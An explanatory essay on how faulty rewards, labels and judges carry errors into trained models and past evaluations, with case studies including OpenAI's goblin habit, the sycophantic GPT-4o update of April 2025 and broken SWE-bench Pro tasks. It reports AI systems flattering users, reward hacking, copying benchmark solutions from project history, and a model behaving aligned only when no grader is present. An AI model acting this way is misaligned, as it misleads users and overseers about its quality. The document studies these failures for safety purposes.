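The first inference is fairly safe, but outputs with goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that the word itself raised the score. The second is weaker because another reward that favored chatty writing in every conversation could also have produced a parallel rise. OpenAI would have to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward to settle this, and it doesn't report having done so.

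In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread on small open models. Using SFT instead of a reward, they trained each model under a fixed system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) on answers that always included the word "Goblin". After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. When they trained with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which is much closer to Nerdy, goblins appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

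Taken alone, the Playful Mentor result counts against OpenAI's explanation. But Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training affects how far a habit spreads. When they trained models to be sycophantic under particular prompts, the gap in sycophancy between those prompts and others averaged 20.7 points. The gap was only 7.4 points when the same models had first gone through goblin training with no system prompt. The researchers attribute this to a default persona that influences a model's behavior under every prompt, and they argue that the effects of training spread when it changes this persona. A habit that would stay confined to one prompt in a fresh model might therefore spread in a commercial model that has been through many stages of training. This is a guess about OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the company can test it.

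Zhao and colleagues limited the spread by penalizing changes to the model's answers under its default prompt. In the helpful-assistant experiment, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% and left the habit intact under the training prompt. In an RL experiment, a similar penalty kept reward hacking at 0.2% or less, while inoculation prompting left it at 23–45%.

### Growth over several generations

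OpenAI has not published how common the habit was in each generation, but invented numbers can show how such a loop behaves. Suppose a habit appears in 0.1% of a model's answers, and each generation of training triples its odds. If *p₀* is the initial share of answers with the habit and *pₙ* is the share after *n* generations,

$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 3^n \cdot \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

| Generation | Share of answers with the habit | Chance that a tester sees it in 100 answers |
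|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 59% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 4 | 7.5% | over 99% |
| 5 | 20% | over 99% |

A tester who reads 100 answers from each model would probably miss the habit in the first two models and find it in the fourth. By then, three generations of training data would contain it. A small scoring error is enough to cause this. Under the formula for the optimal policy, with β at 0.1, the odds that an answer shows the habit triple if such answers score 0.11 points too high.

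If the developers find the faulty reward after the third generation and remove it, the odds stop tripling but don't fall. If 2.6% of the SFT examples contain the habit, about 2.6% of the new model's answers will too. To get back to 0.1%, the developers still have to divide the odds by 27.

New data can dilute the habit. If half of each new training set comes from sources without it, its share halves every generation and falls below 0.1% after five. The same dilution would not have stopped the habit from spreading while the reward was in place, because the reward roughly tripled a rare habit's share each generation, and halving that still leaves the share about 1.5 times larger than before.

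Filtering is faster when the affected examples contain a distinctive word. OpenAI could search for words like "goblin", at the risk of removing some legitimate mentions of frogs. A reward that slightly overrates flattery doesn't produce such a word, so developers would need a classifier to find the flattering examples, and the classifier would mislabel some of them.

### Labels that stay visible in the data

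According to OpenAI, the reward affected later models through the answers it had favored. Training examples can also include an evaluation as text, such as a reward model's score, a quality rating or a grader's verdict. Some developers include these evaluations on purpose so that they can later ask the model for high-quality output. If developers leave one in by accident, the model may learn to rely on it instead of doing the task.

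Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In every question, "(Reward: 5)" appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside each wrong one. All of the training answers were correct. When they then moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained on the questions without marks.

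When the researchers removed all the marks, the models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly, at most about eight percentage points below models trained without marks. An ordinary test would therefore show little sign of the problem.

The meaning of "reward" did not matter in training, since the models learned to follow "Temperature" and the nonsense word "Florp" just as closely. Telling two of the models to ignore the mark made almost no difference. During training, solving the question and picking the option with the 5 always gave the same answer, so training on the correct labels could not favor either strategy.

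The models depended more on the mark when it was more reliable in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced mark 5% of the time after training with marks that were right half the time, and 95% of the time after training with marks that were always right. On mathematics questions, this dependence rose most sharply when the marks were right in roughly 86–94% of cases. Here, a more accurate score is more harmful if it stays in the text, even though developers normally want accurate scores.

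Training on mathematics also damaged the models' own ability. Models trained with perfectly reliable marks answered 32–41% of unmarked questions correctly, compared with 81–87% for models trained with marks that were right half the time. Jia and Wu don't offer a cause, because the mathematics and everyday-knowledge experiments also differed in format and training settings.

Marking a few training examples can be enough to change a model's answers. In one test, 61 of 6,000 training examples carried marks. When a wrong option had the high mark, a Qwen model answered 50% of questions correctly and a Gemma model 48%, compared with 67% and 82% for versions trained without marks. These figures are rough because they come from single training runs and partly different test questions.

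All of the marks were synthetic, and Jia and Wu did not measure how often real pipelines leave such marks in. It is also unclear whether the training created the habit from scratch. A Qwen model trained on general instructions, with no marked examples, already followed a misplaced mark 59.7% of the time. Training on unmarked questions may suppress this existing tendency, which would explain part of the gap between the models trained with and without marks.

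### Describing the evaluator to the model

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) propose deliberately putting information about the evaluation into the training data. Each training prompt describes the evaluator, including its flaws. At deployment, developers replace this description with one of a better evaluator than any used in training. The researchers hope the model will associate its bad habits with the flawed evaluators and drop those habits when the description changes.

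In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model on text that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from four political perspectives, two progressive and two conservative. Each training prompt included a description naming the perspective. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, which the model had never encountered in training. The model treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with randomly shuffled descriptions. The shuffled result shows that the descriptions had to match the data, since adding text to the prompt was not enough.

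The Llama model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method recovered less than half of the drop caused by the biased data. Harris and colleagues also warn that the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, is closely related to the model that wrote the training text and may have preferred its style.

Their other experiment used RL with a deliberately wrong reward. A user offered an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned one point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how "suggestible" the evaluator was, which the prompt stated as a percentage. The researchers trained the model only on levels from 33% to 100%, then tested it at 0%. Its rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the stated percentages.

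Six of the nine training runs behind that average worked well, but three failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree. The test was also fairly easy, because at the lower end of the training range, below 67%, the model already earned more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it.

Harris and colleagues ask whether a model uses this method's description as a "key" or as a "source of truth". A model that uses it as a key interprets "unbiased evaluator" as whatever process the developers actually use under that name, including its faults. It may discount the description if it has learned that no such evaluator exists. A model that uses the description as a source of truth interprets the words literally and behaves as an unbiased evaluator would want. Only this second use produces what the developers intend, so the first would be a reference failure.

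Harris and colleagues expect models to rely at least partly on the description itself, because even a partial clue about an uncertain evaluation is useful, but they are unsure. Jia and Wu's results give some reason for caution. Their models learned to follow "Florp" as readily as "Reward", which suggests that a reliable pairing can matter more in training than what the words mean. An ideal evaluator never appears in training, so the model has no pairing to learn, and the method depends on the model's understanding of the words.

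Descriptions of evaluators can also be wrong. Harris and colleagues reply that it is easier to describe the flaws in feedback than to give flawless feedback. That seems right for flaws the developers know about, such as a political slant, but OpenAI could not have described its reward as favoring goblins before it discovered the problem.

### Traits in data that never mentions them

A marked answer contains something an auditor could search for, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They called this *subliminal learning* and later published the work in *Nature*.

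Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. Then they train a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining numbers, leaving out the instruction. When they ask the student to name its favorite animal, it often says the owl.

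Cloud and colleagues argued that a preference passes from teacher to student only when both start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, a training step that brings such a student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves its weights toward the teacher's, and the student can pick up the teacher's preference for owls as a result. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of one network's internal structure, so a student can connect the numbers to owls only if its structure is nearly the same. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, shuffling the numbers within the responses destroyed the effect.

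*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that shared starting weights greatly help a teacher model pass a preference to a student but are not necessary. Among students whose preference for the target animal rose above that of every comparison model, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same small model. It was 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and were pretrained on their data in different orders.

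Tang and colleagues also showed that simple number frequencies can carry some of the signal. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. This kept 40–92% of the effect in the same small models, but only 5–36% in a larger model family. In the small models, then, much of the "hidden" preference was a skew in number frequencies that could be detected by comparing the teacher with an unbiased model.

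The training method also matters, though researchers have disagreed about how much. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its *rank*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when all the weights were trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with a learning rate tuned for each rank, and the peak disappeared. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

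Feng and colleagues conclude that restricting how a model can change strengthens the transfer, contrary to their expectation, and that full training needs far more data to show the effect. Calling the effect an "artifact" is therefore too dismissive, especially since Tang and colleagues produced it with full training in a small model. But the 3% figure is a good reason not to assume that every model trained on another's output picks up its preferences.

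Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect depends heavily on the prompt. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. In the best case, the student named the wolf as its favorite animal 97.9% of the time under that prompt and less than 1% of the time when the prompt identified it as Qwen. Asking for a favorite animal may miss some of the transfer, since Feng and colleagues found that student models that answer "Qwen" can still put the teacher's animal into their stories.

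*Phantom transfer* is one of two variants that come closer to the way developers build datasets. The teacher answers ordinary requests instead of listing numbers, and a filter removes every answer that seems to reveal the teacher's preference. The preference can still pass, even to a different kind of model. However, Feng and colleagues report that people and model judges can often find subtle traces of the preference in the filtered text, so weak filtering may explain the transfer between models.

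The other variant, *logit-linear selection*, filters an existing set of preference pairs and generates no new text. Researchers measure how much an instruction such as "You love owls" increases a teacher's preference for the winning answer in each pair, then train the student on the pairs with the largest increase. The student can pick up the instructed preference even though the researchers changed none of the answers or labels. A developer who lets a model choose the "best" part of a human preference dataset is also selecting data by a model's preferences, although in these experiments the researchers chose the bias on purpose.

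Most of this research concerns harmless preferences for particular animals. It suggests that, in the goblin case, deleting every creature word from a model's outputs might not remove all of the preference from the data, particularly if the next model is built on the same base model. It is unknown whether any measurable amount of the preference would survive a full-scale training run.

### Toxicity scores with a new purpose

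Even unchanged labels can carry an error into a new model when a later team uses them for a different purpose. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built the Perspective API to help publishers and online platforms moderate comments. It scores how likely readers are to see a comment as "toxic", which Jigsaw defined as rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

A toxicity score can work well in moderation even if it is often wrong, because it moves a comment up a queue and a moderator then reads the comment in context and decides what to do. AI researchers later used the same scores to label data, filter training text and measure how toxic a model's outputs were. A filter deletes any text that scores above a threshold, usually without anyone reading it, and a metric uses the score as the final judgment. The word "toxicity" stayed the same, but a high score first meant that a moderator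 should look at a comment, then that a model should not learn from the text, and then that a model was unsafe.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents in general but 20% of harmless documents about being gay. A filter that uses it will remove ten times as large a share of the harmless documents about being gay. A model trained on what remains will probably write less, and less well, about gay people's lives. If the developers then measure the model's toxicity with the same classifier, the model will score better, partly because the filter's mistakes led it to write less about a subject that the classifier often misjudges.

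In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found much the same pattern. Simple interventions could greatly improve a model's automatic toxicity scores, but they also made the model worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. When the classifier still gave a high toxicity score to an output from a heavily detoxified model, human raters often disagreed. These results are about older models, and developers have since adopted other filters and judges, but the danger of using one classifier as both filter and metric does not depend on the model.

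The scores also changed because Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model from time to time, and researchers did not always know when. The same text could then get a different score under the same name, so a model tested later could look safer than an older one only because the classifier was different.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February and says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Datasets that Perspective filtered will stay in use after the shutdown, but researchers will no longer be able to test new sentences on it to see what it would have removed.

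## Why evaluations can miss the error

The problem with using one toxicity classifier as both filter and metric can arise with any label. If evaluators interpret a label the same way the training raters did, they will count a mistake the model learned from those raters as an improvement.

### An error that training and evaluation share

Suppose an update turns 10% of a model's answers from accurate to flattering and leaves the others unchanged. The developers want accurate answers, so the true change is a loss of ten points. To measure it, they show judges the old and new answers to each prompt and count identical answers as ties. They then subtract the percentage of prompts on which the new model loses from the percentage on which it wins. A share *s* of the judges takes flattery for quality and picks the flattering answer, while the rest pick the accurate one. The measured change, in percentage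 points, is

$$10s - 10(1-s) = 10(2s-1)$$

| Judges who take flattery for quality | Measured change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −10 |
| 30% | −4 | −10 |
| 50% | 0 | −10 |
| 60% | +2 | −10 |
| 80% | +6 | −10 |

The update looks like progress whenever *s* is above one half, and a bigger test doesn't correct the error. If *s* is 60%, a test with 1,000 comparisons, each by a different judge, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 4 points for the apparent improvement. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 2.6 points, and the developers can be almost certain of an improvement that didn't happen.

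A high *s* is also unlikely to be a coincidence. If most training raters prefer flattery, the reward will favor it, and similar people will then approve of the result.

People seem to mistake flattery for quality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read an AI's answer about a dispute in which most people had judged the user to be in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds. In both, some participants got answers that endorsed the user's actions, and others did not. Those who got endorsing answers rated them about 9% higher in quality and were more convinced that the user was right. These results don't give a value for *s*, because each person saw only one kind of answer. Hired raters with no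 stake in the dispute may also be harder to flatter.

Model judges can also share an error, and adding more judges won't remove it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how models and people rated the verbosity of the same answers. The models' ratings correlated much more strongly with the raw length of an answer (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44).

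### Judges that treat the new version differently

If a judge has the same error rates for the old model and the new one, its mistakes shrink the measured difference but don't reverse it. A reversal becomes possible when the error rates depend on which version produced the output. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, expresses this as

$$\text{measured difference} = J \times \text{true difference} + \delta$$

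As before, *J* is one minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, here for the old version. The term δ is how much the new version's measured score rises or falls because the judge's error rates are different for its outputs. Successive versions are often close in quality, so δ can easily outweigh the true difference.

Suppose both versions solve half of their tasks. The judge passes 90% of correct attempts from either version. It passes 20% of the old version's failures but 30% of the new version's, which look more polished. It therefore passes 55% of the old version's attempts and 60% of the new version's, an apparent gain of five points. Correcting the new score with the error rates measured on the old version increases this false gain to about seven points, because the correction divides δ by *J*, which is 0.7 here.

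Li tested for this effect in 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, using 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade agents' fixes to real problems in open-source software. Three model judges each compared all 20 pairs, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons the judge's error rates detectably favored one version. In eight comparisons, relying on the judge alone would have shown an upgrade that the tests could not confirm. When the correction reused the old version's error rates, the comparison's error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, though part of that increase comes from sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies.

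The judges also accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. This may partly reflect errors in the tests, since a capable agent's "failed" patch is more likely to be a good solution that the tests wrongly rejected. Li treats the tests as a reference standard, not as the truth, and has not yet had people review the patches independently.

Developers sometimes monitor a judge by having it repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labeled outputs. Li points out that this can show whether the judge has changed, but not whether a new model's outputs cause it to make new mistakes. A fixed benchmark has the same limitation, so altered rubrics could change a judge's preferences outside the benchmark without changing its benchmark score.

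### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update got through testing.

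OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

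OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers can show how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer 0.2 points less than a frank one, while user feedback gives it 0.6 points more. If feedback has weight *w* and the primary reward has weight 1 − *w*, flattery gains

$$0.6w - 0.2(1-w) = 0.8w - 0.2$$

This is negative when *w* is below 0.25 and positive when it is above. At *w* = 0.20, flattery lowers the model's score by 0.04 points. At *w* = 0.30, it raises the score by 0.04, and a gain of that size can be enough for strong optimisation to make a behavior common. This can happen without any change to the primary reward.

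Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

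OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. But these tests measure side-by-side preferences, usage, and the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn more of them should do well on such a test. This is close to the invented example, with users as the judges.

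The third check was more independent. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive numbers over these impressions and released the update because users in the test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

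OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the written objective was not at fault. The thumbs-up reward and the A/B test both used approval as a sign of quality, and the offline evaluations had no label for sycophancy.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.

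OpenAI describes its explanation of what caused the sycophancy as an early assessment. It reports no training run that left out the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal.

When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the corresponding GPT-5 model. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The real-traffic measurements are better evidence because they don't depend on a fixed set of prompts. But the system card doesn't say whether the grader used in training also produced these figures. If it did, both results would miss any form of flattery that the grader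 overlooks.

### When evaluation applies a different standard

Evaluators can also interpret a label differently from the training raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a deliberate case from the development of InstructGPT. The researchers asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They had not used the second order in training because it required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

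When a user requests a convincing fake medical certificate, a rater following the training instructions should prefer a fluent certificate to a refusal, but the same rater following the evaluation instructions should prefer the refusal. A policy that had learned its training labels perfectly would therefore lose points in evaluation. A developer who looked only at the final score might blame the reward model or the training algorithm rather than the change in instructions. If training and evaluation shared the same error, the policy would not lose points for it, and the developer would get no warning.

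The harmlessness label also changed during the project. At first, raters judged whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how someone might use it. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant or contained violent content. These questions are easier to answer consistently, but they leave out harms that depend on what the user does next.

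Less is known about current practice. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the technical documentation for six model families from five companies and found that developers rarely specify which objective has priority when two conflict. The documentation he surveyed for GPT-4 and later OpenAI models did not mention priorities. However, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does set an order of priorities through a chain of command, in which instructions from a higher authority override those from a lower one. The company says it trains its models to follow the document's principles.

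OpenAI now also evaluates models against this document. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe 596 prompts, each with a short rubric. In one prompt, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a single haiku is acceptable, although a rater thinking about helpfulness would probably prefer three. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

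When training and evaluation use the same public document, the standard is less likely to change by accident, but it still can. Guo and Wolfe say they expected some of the improvement because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Part of GPT-4o's lower score may therefore reflect rules that did not exist when it was trained.

A shared document also doesn't guarantee that the grader applies it as its writers intended. Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for grading, but that the rubrics made the grader more accurate in practice. They checked the rubrics against human-labeled responses, which is a real safeguard, but those responses were hypothetical. The highest-scoring model was also the grader. It may be the best at following the document, or it may score highest because it applies the same interpretation when it answers and when it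 grades.

### Broken tasks in a coding benchmark

Tests that run code don't depend on a judge's taste, but they can misrepresent the task. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

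OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a search for broken tasks in a coding benchmark. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

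The reviewers found four main kinds of fault:

| Fault | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of implementation that the instructions never mention | Rejects working solutions |
| Instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce | Rejects reasonable solutions |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Accepts incomplete solutions |
| Instructions point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests | Rejects solutions that follow the instructions |

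The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one such task, taken from OpenLibrary. A model that followed the instructions would put in one space and fail, because the tests it couldn't see expected two. A post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a test that required a bug. The operator "is not one of" should return "true" when a value is missing from a list, but the test marked "false" as correct.

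Faults like these arise because the tasks come from real software projects, where programmers wrote tests to check one particular change and could ask each other what a vague description meant.

Most of the faults lower scores, yet the best models passed about 587 tasks. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so even a model that solved all of those must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 105. Some of these passes probably came from tests that checked too little. Models may also have guessed the unstated requirements or found the answers elsewhere. A developer can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

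The audit may also have missed more false acceptances than false rejections, because an incomplete solution that passes doesn't leave a suspicious failure to investigate, as a good solution that fails does. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both groups looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so neither count includes faults in tasks it didn't flag.

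### Whether a benchmark measures what its name claims

Even if every task works, a benchmark can measure less than its name implies. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. For example, a test of "mathematical reasoning" made up entirely of problems with convenient numbers is weak evidence of how a model would do with awkward ones.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested and gave "harmlessness" as an example. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

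Two benchmarks for "harmlessness" can rank the same models differently even if neither contains an error. One may count refusals of dangerous requests, while the other also penalizes refusals of innocent ones. A developer who reports only the first score repeats the misunderstanding that made Anthropic's early models evasive.

A benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out part of what it is meant to cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. The offline tests of GPT-4o could have been perfectly repeatable even if none of them measured sycophancy.

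The figures from Bean and colleagues describe published benchmarks up to 2024, not companies' internal tests, which may be better or worse. The reviewers' judgments are also somewhat subjective, and when two of them coded the same article, their agreement was only moderate. But a missing definition or statistical test is easier to identify than a contested concept, so the finding that few articles report uncertainty is probably more reliable than the findings about contested concepts.

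### When independent tests and real use catch errors

Evaluations don't have to repeat the mistakes of training. If the developers in the flattery example checked the changed answers against the facts, they would find the full ten-point loss, whatever the judges preferred. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had people judge whether a software project could accept an agent's work without substantial extra effort, and compared their judgments with the test scores (METR, 2025). Reviewers can notice failings that the tests don't check, such as poor test coverage in the agent's own work.

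Outsiders also found problems with SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI published its audit. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from a project's history instead of solving the task. The scores were another warning sign, since OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 got 31 points on SWE-bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on other coding tests. The low score could reflect a real weakness in the model, but such a large gap between tests of the same skill is a good reason to inspect the tasks.

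New evaluators may share the original raters' errors. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs about as strongly as the original group did. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of a few individuals, but it does not rule out errors that come from the instructions or from a preference most people share.

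The GPT-4o problem became apparent within days of real use, partly because the change was large and affected many kinds of conversation. Real use can also reveal rare errors that a test would probably miss. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including an example, while a service with 100 million conversations will produce about 1,000. Someone still has to recognize and report these cases. In the goblin case, users complained months before OpenAI found the faulty reward.

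Users are less likely to report an error that they enjoy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, even though it had made them less inclined to repair their relationships. The other party to the conflict had the most reason to object but never saw the conversation. A milder version of the GPT-4o update might therefore have stayed in use much longer.

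Some errors appear only under conditions that ordinary tests and conversations lack. Hacker-Opus, for example, appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy. To find such errors, evaluators have to recreate the conditions that trigger them.

Model judges do little to reduce the amount of independent checking needed. Li recommends labeling current outputs from both versions on the same tasks instead of relying on a judge or its old error rates. When 80 tasks had such labels, adding the judge's verdicts reduced the uncertainty of the comparison by only 5%.

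## Checking data and rewards before training

By the time an evaluation finds a misspecified label, developers have already trained a model on it. They can look for errors before training by rechecking a sample of labels, working out what a preference dataset rewards, scoring pairs of nearly identical outputs, and trying to exploit their own training environments.

### Relabeling a sample

The simplest check needs only a random sample of labeled items and someone to judge them again. If a share *p* of the labels contains a certain error, the chance that a sample of *n* items includes at least one case is

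$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of labels with the error | Sample needed for a 95% chance of one case |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a labeling error, reviewers need to read about 3/*p* answers, where *p* is the fraction of labels with the error. An error in 0.5% of labels therefore takes a sample of about 600, if reviewers recognize it on sight. If they recognize it only half the time, they need about 1,200. One case may not look like a problem, since a reviewer who finds one mention of a goblin in 600 answers will probably move on. A 95% chance of finding at least three cases takes about 1,260 answers, even if reviewers recognize every case.

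Finding faulty labels takes fewer samples if they are drawn from where errors are likely. If 0.5% of a dataset's labels are faulty and all of them fall in the tenth that deals with emotional topics, they make up 5% of that part, and a random sample of 59 labels from it has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty label.

Relabeling also shows how often two raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

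$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here *A* is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two raters who each call 90% of replies harmless would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is only 0.17.

Rajan used repeated labeling to count wrong answers in the training data of an open coding agent, which consisted of bug fixes that had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of these fixes alongside the correct ones, and 169 behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong and the rest harmless or unclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see those verdicts, confirmed 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. The two models agreed on 79% of the 169 fixes, with a κ of 0.58. The share of wrong fixes among the 873 is 6.4% if both models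 have to agree and 10.5% if one is enough. No person labeled any of these fixes, and two Claude models may make the same mistake.

Agreement can't rule out a shared mistake because neither *A* nor *C* depends on what the developers meant. If every rater counts any mention of a medicine as medical advice, κ will be 1 even if the developers meant only personal recommendations. To find the misreading, developers have to compare the labels with the judgment of someone who doesn't share it, such as the person who wrote the principle. Ziegler and colleagues did this by comparing their own choices of summaries with their hired raters' choices.

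A model that relabels the data may also fail to choose between the two responses in a pair. In the study by Revel and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo returned no preference for 73% of the pairs from Anthropic's dataset, so its rates of agreement with the human raters cover only about a quarter of those pairs.

### Describing what preference data reward

Relabeling checks labels one at a time, so it can miss a pattern visible only across many labels, such as a slight preference for long answers. Several methods are meant to describe such patterns in words.

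*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), an early method, reverses constitutional AI by starting from raters' choices and searching for principles that would reproduce them. A language model reads each pair of responses and proposes reasons for the choice. Software groups similar reasons and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the principles that best predict the choices become the "constitution".

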